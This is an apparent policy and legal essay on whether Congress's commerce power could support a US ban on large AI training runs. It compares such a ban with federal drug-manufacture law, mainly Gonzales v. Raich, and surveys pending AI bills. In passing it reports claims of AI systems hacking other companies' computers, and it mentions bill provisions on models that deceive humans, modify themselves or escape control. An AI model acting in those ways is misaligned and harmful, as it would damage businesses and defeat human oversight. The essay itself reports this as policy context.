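# Federal bans on making drugs, machine guns and nuclear material as precedents for a US ban on AI training

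## What a training ban would forbid and how courts test federal power

Congress has several times made it a crime to manufacture something in the United States. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 forbids making the drugs on a federal list without federal permission. Since 1986, federal law has barred private citizens from making new machine guns for themselves. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, forbids producing plutonium or enriched uranium without a federal licence. These laws are manufacture bans, which forbid making a thing either directly or by forbidding anyone to possess what they have made. Some lawmakers and campaigners now want a comparable law called a training ban, which would make it a crime to carry out AI training runs above a stated size or capability anywhere in the country. A company charged under such a law would probably argue that Congress had no power to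 pass it, and the government's lawyers would cite the three older laws in response.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights, feeds in text one small piece, or token, at a time, and has the program predict the next token. The program measures how wrong the prediction was, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers. Engineers measure the size of a run in operations (single additions or multiplications) and commonly estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1,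 from 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Some of the proposed bans set their thresholds above this figure and others set them below it.

### The terms of the proposals

One bill before Congress in December 2026 contains a training ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A system counts if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity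 or strip people of control. A second provision would impose an immediate but temporary halt on "advanced" systems, meaning those whose training took 10^25 or more operations. Llama 3.1 would have exceeded that threshold. The halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

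The capability threshold was lower earlier in September, when Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set it at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

A further prohibition may matter more in practice than either of these. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but detailed reading of the text, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill applies that label to anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and gives six examples, starting with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others, listed in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026),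 include deceiving humans, modifying one's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason pointed out that the sponsors have described today's models as able to automate research. It also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models had lately been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. If Reason's reading is right, the bill would outlaw products already on sale, regardless of the size of the training run that produced them. Casar, however, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

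The ban would cover any "person or entity". People would face up to 20 years in prison and companies would face dissolution. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in a September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

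Campaign groups have drawn the line elsewhere. ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants a prohibition on superintelligence itself, with no compute figure attached. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, define it as AI powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete" humanity, and they think it good for a country to ban that alone, without waiting for others. They treat precursors differently, a word that for them takes in computing power and the AI systems now in use. Those have too many military and economic uses for one country to give them up on trust, so they would limit them only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, went the other way in November 2025, with a draft international agreement built on numbers. It would prohibit training runs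 above 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of what Llama 3.1 took, and would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. A treaty of that sort would normally need an American statute behind it before a prosecutor could charge anyone, which leads back to what Congress may enact. (Whether any such number stays meaningful as training methods improve is a separate difficulty.)

The other prominent bills would not ban training. The closest to a ban is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. It would forbid deploying a system above its threshold, which Congress Docket lists as more than 10^26 operations, without going through a federal evaluation programme. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and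 has had no floor debate since. S. 4214, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop new data centres from being built but leave existing ones free to train. The AI Kill Switch Act, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action. A discussion draft, Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, contains governance rules for developers of the most capable models.

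None of this is close to becoming law. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report that Fortune published in September, gave the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Casar has talked of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

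### The power to pass it

A state legislature could forbid training runs within its borders under its general authority over health and safety. Congress has no such general authority and can pass laws only under the powers the Constitution grants it, known as its enumerated powers. For criminal bans on private conduct, Congress usually relies on the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, together with a clause allowing laws "necessary and proper" to carry out its enumerated powers.

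The Supreme Court sorts what Congress may regulate under the Commerce Clause into three categories. The first is the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways, waterways and telephone networks. The second is the things and people moving in that commerce, along with the vehicles and equipment that carry them. The third is activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even if they stay inside one state. The first two categories would support many AI laws. For instance, Congress could forbid anyone to ship chips across a state line for use in a prohibited run, or to send the finished weights over the internet. But a training ban would also apply to a run in a single building in Texas, on chips that have been there for years, producing a model that never leaves. To ban that run, the government would need the third category, which is the subject of nearly all the hard cases.

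The reach of Congress's power over interstate commerce goes back to *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), a case about a wheat farmer. In 1941 federal rules meant to hold up the price of wheat allowed Roscoe Filburn of Ohio to plant 11.1 acres. He planted 23, harvested 239 bushels too many, and was penalized 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11 in all. Filburn objected that the extra wheat was for feeding animals and baking bread on his own farm and had nothing to do with interstate trade. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy any and may be tempted to sell if prices rise. One farm has no effect on the national price, but the Court looked at home consumption across the country, which was large enough to swing total demand. Lawyers use the term aggregation for judging an activity's effect on commerce by adding up everyone who does it.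 The government would hardly need aggregation to regulate a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, but would need it to regulate a graduate student who goes slightly over the threshold.

Courts also don't require Congress to prove that an activity affects commerce. Under the rational basis test, they ask only whether Congress could reasonably have believed that the activity, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce. *Katzenbach v. McClung* (1964) concerned a family barbecue restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, that refused to serve Black customers in its dining room. Its main link to interstate commerce was about $70,000 worth of meat a year that its local supplier had bought from out of state. The Court upheld the Civil Rights Act as applied to the restaurant because Congress had a rational basis for thinking that discrimination in restaurants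 burdened interstate trade. Under this test, the government would not have to prove how dangerous advanced AI is to defend a training ban, because a reasonable belief about its effects on commerce would be enough.

For almost sixty years after the New Deal fights of the 1930s, the Supreme Court never held that a federal law regulating private conduct exceeded Congress's power under the Commerce Clause. It did so in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), ruling five to four that Congress had no power to pass the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a crime to knowingly possess a gun in a school zone. The defendant, Alfonso Lopez Jr., was a twelfth-grader who had carried a concealed handgun into a San Antonio high school in 1992. Texas charged him first but dropped its charges when federal prosecutors took over, and a federal judge sentenced him to six months.

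Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion weighed four factors, which later courts have treated as a checklist. The most important was whether the activity is economic. Lopez was carrying a gun in a school, which does not involve buying, selling or producing anything, whereas Filburn was farming. Rehnquist made an exception for a law that is an essential part of a comprehensive scheme, meaning a broad set of market rules whose purpose would suffer if local activity were left out. The school-zone law stood by itself, so the exception did not apply, but the Court later relied on it in the medical-marijuana case *Gonzales v. Raich*. A firm that trains a model to sell access to it looks much more like Filburn than like Lopez. A university lab that trains a model to study it and then deletes it is harder to classify.

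The Court also looked for a jurisdictional element, a requirement that prosecutors prove a link to interstate commerce in each case, and found none. This is the easiest defect to fix. Congress rewrote the school-zone law in 1996 to cover only guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, which is nearly all guns, and appeals courts have upheld the new version. Hawley's bill already has similar wording. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers people who produce an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", including by taking steps to start a training run. But under that wording, a lab that trains a model only for its own researchers could argue that the model is not for use in commerce. The Sanders–Casar bill is meant to cover such a lab, since it forbids internal deployment too. Its sponsors' September summary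 has no commerce wording, though a summary might well leave it out.

The Court next considered whether Congress had made findings, which are statements, usually in the law itself, of why the activity affects interstate commerce. Congress does not have to make them, but they help judges see a connection that is not obvious, and it had made none when it passed the school-zone law. A training ban would surely include some. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders already describes cases in which AI systems hacked into other companies' computers, and Congress could easily describe that kind of harm to businesses as an effect on commerce.

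The last factor was how closely guns in schools were linked to interstate commerce. The government argued that they lead to violent crime, whose costs insurance spreads across the country, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. Rehnquist did not deny these effects, but he objected that the same reasoning would let Congress regulate all crime, family life and schooling, leaving nothing for the states alone. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had abandoned the rational basis test. He thought the law passed that test because Congress could reasonably believe that gun violence damages education and that education matters a great deal to the economy.

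Supporters of a training ban could run into this problem. Their main public argument is that a training run could produce a model that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, which would damage the economy along with everything else. That causal chain is longer than the one the Court rejected, though the harm would be far greater. Government lawyers would do better to start from the fact that companies use training to make products they sell nationwide. They could do so whatever the sponsors' motives were, because the Court has long accepted commerce laws with moral or safety aims. Reason objects most to the bill covering products already on the market, but that coverage makes the bill easier to defend as a regulation of commerce. A ban confined to superintelligence would be harder to defend this way because nobody sells superintelligence yet.

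Five years later, *United States v. Morrison* (2000) showed that congressional findings alone are not enough to uphold a law. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, said that two football players had raped her, and she sued them under a section of the Violence Against Women Act that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue in federal court. This time Congress had compiled a long record of how such violence keeps women from travelling and working. The same five justices struck the section down anyway. They held that such violence is not economic activity, and they refused to add up its effects across the country as the Court had done for wheat growing. So rational basis review gives Congress leeway in judging how large an effect is, but judges decide for themselves whether the activity is economic enough for its effects to be added up.

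### How much a precedent proves

A lawyer defending a training ban will cite every older ban still in force, but "still in force" can mean very different things. A Supreme Court holding, the ruling that decides a case, binds every other US court until the Court overrules it, while passing remarks in the same opinion bind no one.

Agreement among the federal appeals courts is weaker. Each of the twelve regional appeals courts binds only the courts in its own region. If nine have upheld a law, a tenth will hesitate to disagree but may still do so, and the Supreme Court is not bound by any of them. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a case about what prosecutors must prove against people barred from having guns, the Court rejected a reading of the statute on which the appeals courts had long agreed. That case did not turn on the Constitution, but the Court is just as free to reject the appeals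 courts' agreement on a constitutional question.

When the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, it decides nothing. It receives thousands of requests a year and accepts around sixty, and the justices have said repeatedly that a refusal expresses no view of who was right. Advocates still cite refusals, saying "the Court let the ruling stand". A long series of refusals does suggest that fewer than four justices, the number needed to accept a case, were eager to reopen the question, but that interest changes with the Court's membership.

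A statute that nobody has challenged is the weakest evidence of federal power. It shows that Congress believed it had the power and that presidents agreed, and judges give some respect to long practice. But people may leave a law alone because it is plainly valid, or because it affects only a few companies that would rather keep their licences than sue. Of the three older bans, the drug law has the strongest support, a Supreme Court holding. Appeals court rulings support the machine-gun ban, and the nuclear ban rests mostly on the fact that hardly anyone has contested it.

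People who think a training ban would survive tend to argue that Congress may forbid production, even local production, to control a national market. Others would rest the ban on national defence, arguing that some materials are so dangerous that control over them belongs to the federal government whether or not there is a market for them. Opponents answer that making something is not commerce, and that Congress must wait until somebody sells or ships it. Some lawyers think the government would probably win the argument over federal power, and that the real obstacle is individual rights, especially free speech.

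## Banning production to control a market: the Controlled Substances Act

Before 1970, Congress controlled drugs mainly through taxes. The Harrison Act of 1914 required producers and sellers of opiates and cocaine to register with the government and pay a tax. The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 did the same for marijuana, with taxes so high and paperwork so heavy that hardly anyone could trade legally. Anyone who did comply was admitting to a crime under state law. The psychologist Timothy Leary challenged his marijuana conviction on that ground, and the Supreme Court reversed it in 1969. The next year, Congress replaced most of the older laws with the Controlled Substances Act, which relied on its power to regulate commerce.

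### How the Act bans production

The main offence, in section 841 of title 21 of the US Code, is knowingly or intentionally manufacturing a controlled substance without authorisation under the Act. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant sold anything or that anything crossed a state line. Section 802 defines "manufacture" to include producing, preparing, extracting, synthesising, processing and repackaging a drug. "Production" includes planting, growing and harvesting, so someone who grows a single marijuana plant at home is a manufacturer. Doctors and pharmacists who prepare a drug for a patient are exempt if they follow state law, but people who make a drug for themselves are not. A first offender who grows fewer than 50 marijuana plants faces up to five years in prison. For heroin, cocaine and most other drugs under the tightest controls, the ordinary maximum is 20 years,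 the same as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The Act sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical uses, their potential for abuse and how dependent people become on them. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD, and nobody may make them except for approved research. The drugs in schedules II to V have medical uses, and companies make them in bulk with federal permission. They range from fentanyl and oxycodone down to some codeine cough syrups. Congress wrote the first lists itself and let the Attorney General add drugs, remove them or move them between schedules, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) now does. To keep chemists from evading the list by slightly altering a molecule, the law has since 1986 also treated an unlisted drug as a schedule I drug if it closely resembles a listed one in structure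 and effect and is intended for human consumption.

A company that wants to make oxycodone has to register with the DEA every year. For schedule I and II drugs, the agency is supposed to limit bulk manufacturers to the number needed for an adequate and competitive supply, because fewer factories are easier to watch. Under section 826, it also estimates each year how much of each of these drugs the country needs for medicine, research, export and reserve stocks, and divides the total into quotas for the registered manufacturers. A registered company that exceeds its quota still breaks the law.

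Researchers can get permission to work with schedule I drugs if federal health officials approve their qualifications and project. This exception has been narrow. For about fifty years, until 2021, a farm at the University of Mississippi was the only federally approved grower of marijuana for research.

Since 1988 the Act has also covered listed chemicals that people use to make illegal drugs. Many of these chemicals have ordinary industrial or medical uses as well. Dealers must keep records and report suspicious orders. Anyone who possesses a listed chemical intending to make a controlled substance commits a crime, even without making any. After home laboratories began turning cold medicine into methamphetamine, Congress also limited how much pseudoephedrine a shopper can buy in a day and required shops to keep a log of buyers.

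Congress explained in section 801 why it was regulating drugs that never leave a state. It found that local manufacture, sale and possession have a substantial and direct effect on interstate commerce, partly because many drugs cross state lines after manufacture and partly because local dealing adds to the interstate traffic. It also found that nobody can distinguish drugs made and sold within one state from the same drugs made elsewhere, so controlling only drugs from elsewhere would be impractical. It therefore concluded that federal control of the local trade was essential to controlling the interstate trade. Congress gave no figures for these findings, and it made no finding about people who grow a plant for their own use.

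Section 801 also mentions the drug treaties. The most important is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which the United States joined in 1967. According to *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), DEA's order changing marijuana's legal status, the treaty requires member countries to confine listed drugs to medical and scientific uses, license the drugs' manufacturers and give each one a quota. Many parts of the Act exist to carry out those duties. For marijuana, the treaty also requires the government to buy growers' whole crops and run the wholesale trade itself, except in finished medicines.

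The treaty could have given the Act a second constitutional basis. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it could not have passed the same law without one. Some justices have since wanted to narrow that ruling. When the Court considered the reach of the Controlled Substances Act, it decided the case on the commerce power alone. *Holland* would help the government defend a training ban only if the ban carried out a treaty, such as the one MIRI has drafted.

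### Six plants in California

Diane Monson grew six marijuana plants at her home in northern California, on her doctor's recommendation, to treat severe back pain and muscle spasms. The state's voters had legalised medical marijuana in 1996. On August 15, 2002, county deputies and DEA agents came to her house. The deputies decided that her plants were legal, but the agents disagreed, and a three-hour standoff followed. According to SCOTUSblog, the county's district attorney telephoned the federal prosecutor to object, and Monson read California's law aloud while the agents cut the plants down. The other plaintiff, Angel Raich, had a doctor who believed that going without marijuana could kill her. She was too ill to grow her own, so two caregivers grew it for her free of charge.

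The women accepted that the Act as a whole was valid but asked the courts to stop the federal government from enforcing it against them. Lawyers call this an as-applied challenge, as opposed to a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its uses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, sided with the women. It treated growing marijuana at home for medical use, without sale and with a state's approval, as a separate class of activity that had little to do with drug trafficking.

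In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court ruled against the women by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five justices, and Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result for different reasons. Two members of the *Lopez* majority, Scalia and Anthony Kennedy, this time sided with the government. Stevens called the facts troubling and thought the women had strong arguments that marijuana helped them. But the Court decided only whether Congress had the power to forbid it, and left their separate due process claim open.

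### Stevens's argument

Stevens first had to show that growing marijuana is an economic activity, because judges since *Morrison* had been unwilling to add up the effects of noneconomic activity. His opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), uses a 1966 dictionary's definition of economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities." Marijuana is a commodity with a large and profitable, though illegal, national market, and growing it is production whether or not the grower means to sell it. Stevens could therefore treat Monson's case like that of Filburn, the wheat farmer, rather than that of Lopez, the schoolboy.

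He then argued that marijuana is fungible, meaning that one batch can replace another. Marijuana from Monson's garden looks and works the same as marijuana from a trafficker, so an agent who finds some in a house cannot tell where it came from. If every owner could claim to have grown it at home, the ban on interstate trade would be very hard to enforce.

Home-grown marijuana can also end up in the national market. Stevens argued that high prices there would tempt home growers to sell, as the Court had said of wheat farmers in *Wickard*. Congress had wanted to support the price of wheat and to eliminate the marijuana trade, but production for home use could frustrate either aim. Stevens therefore did not think it mattered that the drug market was illegal.

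Stevens did not have to prove that any of this was happening, because the rational basis test required only that Congress could reasonably have believed that exempting home production would leave what he called "a gaping hole" in the Act. The women pointed out that Congress had never made a finding about medical marijuana grown under state law. Stevens replied that the Court had never required such specific findings, except where a law raised a special concern such as free speech.

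Stevens's last step was to consider everyone who makes or possesses marijuana, whereas the Ninth Circuit had considered only patients like Monson and Raich. He cited earlier cases holding that once a class of activity is within federal power, courts may not exempt individual instances of it because their own effect is trivial. Monson and Raich also wanted only an exemption from the law, while the challengers in *Lopez* and *Morrison* had attacked a whole provision. Their admission that the law was valid badly hurt Monson and Raich's case.

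The Controlled Substances Act also covered far more than the school-zone law, which was a short statute on a single subject. In 1970 Congress listed 42 opiates, 22 opium derivatives and 17 hallucinogens, including marijuana, in schedule I alone, and it regulated thousands of lawful manufacturers, doctors and pharmacies under the other schedules. The ban on growing marijuana therefore fitted the exception that Rehnquist had left open in *Lopez* for an essential part of a comprehensive scheme.

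Stevens combined two arguments without saying whether either would have been enough alone. If growing marijuana is itself economic activity, Congress can regulate it based on its aggregate effect on interstate commerce and hardly needs to rely on the larger regulatory scheme. If it is not economic activity, Congress's power to regulate it depends entirely on that scheme.

### Scalia's separate route

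Scalia thought the usual account of the three categories was misleading. He pointed out that an activity that merely affects interstate commerce is not itself interstate commerce, so the power to regulate it cannot come from the Commerce Clause alone. It comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress choose reasonable means of making its regulation of commerce work. When Congress uses that power to remove local obstacles to interstate trade, *Lopez* and *Morrison* require the activity to be economic. But Congress may regulate "even noneconomic local activity" when it needs to do so to make its rules for the interstate market work (excerpted in Princeton University's *Gonzales v. Raich*).

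In *Raich* this mattered mostly for possession. Scalia, like Stevens, classed the manufacture of drugs as economic activity, but he thought simple possession was not. He concluded that Congress could ban possession too, because it was trying to eliminate the interstate market and marijuana kept at home could be sold at any time. The same reasoning could apply to the university lab that deletes its model after studying it. Even if a court decided that the lab's work was not economic, the government could win by showing that exempting labs would undermine its control of the commercial market.

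The argument works only alongside a genuine regulation of an interstate market, and the local rule must be reasonably adapted to making that regulation effective. A statute that forbade a single kind of training run and regulated nothing else would be much harder to defend with this argument than one with charters, inspections and rules for selling AI. Scalia's opinion is not binding, because Stevens had five votes without him, but appeals courts have often borrowed from it. Some of Scalia's usual allies were disappointed. *Gonzales v. Raich: Wickard v. Filburn Displaced*, an essay published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that a justice known for interpreting the Constitution by its original meaning had not done so here.

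### The dissents and the replies to them

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the main dissent, and Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas joined most of it. She said that if she lived in California she would not have voted for the medical-marijuana law, but she valued a state's freedom to try it. She objected that the majority's method rewarded Congress for passing broader laws. The Court had struck down a narrow ban on guns near schools in *Lopez*, but under the majority's reasoning a local ban survives if it is part of a large enough statute. Congress could therefore have saved the school-zone law by banning guns everywhere, which in her view made *Lopez* little more than advice on drafting.

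She also thought the dictionary definition of "economic" set no limit on Congress's power, because nearly everything people do for themselves reduces demand for something they could buy. Parents who look after their own children don't pay for day care, and a family playing charades doesn't buy cinema tickets. She did not think *Wickard* went that far. The wheat programme had exempted small growers, and when Filburn planted, that included anyone growing less than 200 bushels, or about six tons. The Court in 1942 also had figures showing that wheat used on farms affected the national market. In *Raich* the government had no comparable evidence about patients who grew their own marijuana, only Congress's general assertions. If judges always defer to assertions like those, she warned, "little may be left to the notion of enumerated powers."

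Thomas's own dissent in *Gonzales v. Raich* went further. Thomas (2005) wrote that "commerce" in the founding era meant buying, selling, bartering and related transport, and that people contrasted it with farming and manufacturing. Monson and Raich bought and sold nothing, and their marijuana never left California. If Congress could regulate that, he argued, it could regulate almost anything, including quilting bees and potluck suppers. He also rejected the substantial-effects test itself, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce and does not mention activities that affect it.

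Thomas took the Necessary and Proper Clause more seriously as a basis for the law. He accepted that a general ban on growing marijuana locally may be a suitable way to stop the interstate trade, since unregulated growers could add to both supply and demand, and defenders of a training ban could use this concession. But he required an obvious and direct connection between that trade and the ban as applied to the particular people before the Court, while the majority required only a reasonable one. Officials could identify California's patients, who needed a doctor's recommendation, and the state was setting up a registry with identity cards. State law also forbade patients to pass the drug on. Few people had registered in the states that allowed medical marijuana, and many police officers said that the new laws had not affected their work. Morphine and amphetamines were already available on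 prescription, and nobody thought this had ruined federal drug control. Thomas doubted that any medical marijuana that did leak could make a difference in a market worth billions of dollars.

He added that a law has to be "proper" as well as necessary. Defining crimes and protecting health are mainly the states' work, and he thought the states would have very little of that work left if Congress could ban making any product with an interstate market.

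In partial reply, Stevens argued that if growing marijuana for medical use was beyond federal power because it was local and unpaid, then so was growing it for fun, or growing any other drug at home, whether or not a state approved. He thought an exemption that large would plainly affect the national market. He also doubted that California's patients were as separate from that market as Thomas supposed. Doctors there could recommend marijuana for almost any condition it might relieve, some would do so dishonestly, and patients were unlikely to stop growing it as soon as they recovered. In any case, a state cannot take an activity out of federal reach by legalising it, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

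In reply to the point about drafting, Scalia argued that Congress cannot save a local ban by attaching it to any large statute, because the ban must be necessary to make the interstate regulation work. He did not think a ban on guns in schools would have met that condition, since allowing them would not have undercut any wider federal regulation of commerce.

His reply is reasonable, but it depends on judges checking whether the local ban is needed, and the majority's rational basis test requires very little checking. O'Connor had the stronger argument on the evidence, because nobody showed the Court how much medical marijuana was reaching the illegal market. The majority won because it put the burden of proof on the challengers, and a court that moved that burden to the government could reach a different result on the same facts.

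### The state markets and *Canna Provisions v. Bondi*

About nine states allowed medical marijuana when the Court decided *Raich*. By April 2026, forty did, according to the DEA, and about half the states also let adults buy it for recreation. Since the end of 2014, Congress's annual spending laws have barred the Justice Department from using money to interfere with state medical-marijuana programmes. Those laws don't protect recreational businesses, but the department has mostly left them alone too.

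The Supreme Court relied on *Raich* again in *Taylor v. United States* (2016), upholding a man's conviction under the federal robbery statute for robbing marijuana dealers in Virginia. Seven justices reasoned that *Raich* had already put even the local marijuana trade within Congress's power, so prosecutors did not have to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. Only Thomas dissented. In a 2021 statement on a tax case that the Court had declined to hear, he wrote that federal marijuana policy had become a "half-in, half-out regime" that no longer resembled the complete ban the Court had thought it was upholding in 2005.

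Three Massachusetts cannabis businesses and a fourth owned by Gyasi Sellers then based a lawsuit on that statement. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed with the Supreme Court by Boies, Schiller and colleagues, argued first that *Raich* had been wrong from the start. They pointed out that the Court in *Wickard* had never used the phrase "rational basis" and had looked at actual effects on the wheat market. The later cases that applied the rational-basis test concerned goods or services with some tie to interstate trade, such as the out-of-state meat at the Birmingham restaurant. They also said that the Court had moved away from *Raich* in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), when five justices thought the commerce power did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance.

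That case both helps and hurts them. The five justices objected to Congress forcing inactive people into a market, and somebody who grows marijuana is not inactive. But four of the five, including Scalia and Thomas, also explained why *Raich* had been different. They described the ban on growing marijuana as the only practicable way to enforce the ban on interstate traffic, because nobody could tell local marijuana from interstate marijuana. This is a stricter standard than the one Stevens had used.

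Second, the businesses argued that even if Congress had once been right about those facts, they had since changed. They said state-licensed marijuana is now easy to tell apart from marijuana in the interstate trade, because regulators track it from the plant to the shop and require labels. They also claimed that legal state markets had reduced the interstate trade instead of adding to it.

The claim about tracking is stronger than the one about leakage. A label identifies marijuana in a jar in a licensed shop, but not after someone takes it out of the jar. Experience also varies by state. In 2018 the chief federal prosecutor in Oregon complained that growers there were producing far more than Oregonians could consume and that the surplus was ending up in other states. The courts never weighed this evidence because the case ended before anyone could present it.

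A federal trial judge dismissed the lawsuit in July 2024. He found the arguments for reconsidering the law persuasive but considered himself bound by *Raich*. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, affirmed the dismissal in May 2025. It noted that Congress had held back only on medical marijuana and still fully banned selling marijuana for other purposes, which the plaintiffs said was their business. The judges therefore saw no reason to think that Congress had given up its aim or that *Raich* no longer applied.

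In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Supreme Court Should Hear Case Seeking to Overturn Gonzales v. Raich*, Ilya Somin, a law professor who has criticised *Raich* since 2005, urged the Court to take the appeal. He noted that Thomas was the only justice left from the Court that had decided *Raich*. He also argued that the country had needed a constitutional amendment to ban alcohol production in 1919, and he saw no reason why marijuana should be different. The usual answer is that the Court then took a much narrower view of the commerce power, which it abandoned before *Wickard*. The Court declined to hear the case on December 15, 2025, so *Raich* remains binding. JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws* reported that the businesses could not get the four votes they needed, despite support from the Cato Institute and other groups.

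### Marijuana's new schedule

Three days later President Trump signed an executive order on marijuana research, and in April 2026 the Justice Department acted on it. According to the Center for Medicinal Cannabis Research's *DOJ Places FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana Products in Schedule III* (2026), the department placed marijuana medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration and state-licensed medical marijuana in schedule III, alongside ketamine. All other marijuana stays in schedule I, including everything grown for recreation and probably Monson's six plants, since she had a doctor's recommendation but no licence.

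Unlicensed production is still illegal after the change. Section 841 applies to every schedule, so a grower still needs federal permission, and the order sets up a quick way for state licence holders to get it. *Medical Marijuana Companies Sue DEA In Federal Court Over Restrictions* (Angell, 2026) reported that the DEA had registered hundreds of these licence holders by October. The companies sued over conditions that the agency had attached. On November 25 a federal appeals court paused the new restrictions while it considers the case (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*).

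Opponents of the April order, including the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana and the attorneys general of Indiana and Nebraska, want the courts to cancel it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026). The department had skipped the usual scientific procedure by using a provision that lets it schedule a drug directly to meet treaty obligations. The challengers argue that a 1977 ruling bars the department from using this provision to move marijuana below schedule II. On September 9, the appeals court in Washington refused to block the order while the case continues, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge* (2026). A separate proposal would move the rest of marijuana to schedule III as well. By early November, the two sides had filed their closing arguments on that proposal and were waiting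 for an administrative judge's decision, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026).

These disputes are about how officials have used the Act, so the government could lose all of them without weakening Congress's power to ban production. The April order could still help either side in a future challenge to *Raich*. In it, the DEA praises the states for building strong systems against diversion, or leakage into illegal markets. A licensed grower would quote that passage to show that the government no longer believes local marijuana is impossible to control separately. Government lawyers could answer that the order brings state growers into the federal system of registration and quotas, making the scheme more comprehensive than it was when the Justice Department was not enforcing the ban against them.

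### Which facts the ruling depended on

A national market in marijuana already existed, and Congress had the power to ban it. Monson and Raich accepted this, and none of the nine justices disputed it. The Court therefore had to decide only whether Congress could also ban some local production to make the national ban work.

It could, mainly because home-grown marijuana was the same product as the marijuana in that market and its owner could sell it at any time. Stevens and Scalia both relied on this fact, as did the four justices who reinterpreted *Raich* in 2012, and the Massachusetts businesses tried hardest to disprove it. If home-grown marijuana had been useless to anyone but the grower, Stevens could still have argued that growers buy less from dealers, but he would have lost his point about leakage and most of his point about enforcement.

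It also helped that Congress had put the ban inside a detailed system covering legal and illegal drugs, and had stated in the law why the ban needed to cover local activity. The majority also treated growing a plant as producing a commodity, and therefore as economic activity, even though nobody was paid.

The government did not have to show that Monson's six plants affected anything, that patients' marijuana was reaching dealers, or that marijuana was especially dangerous.

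## The 1986 machine-gun ban after Lopez

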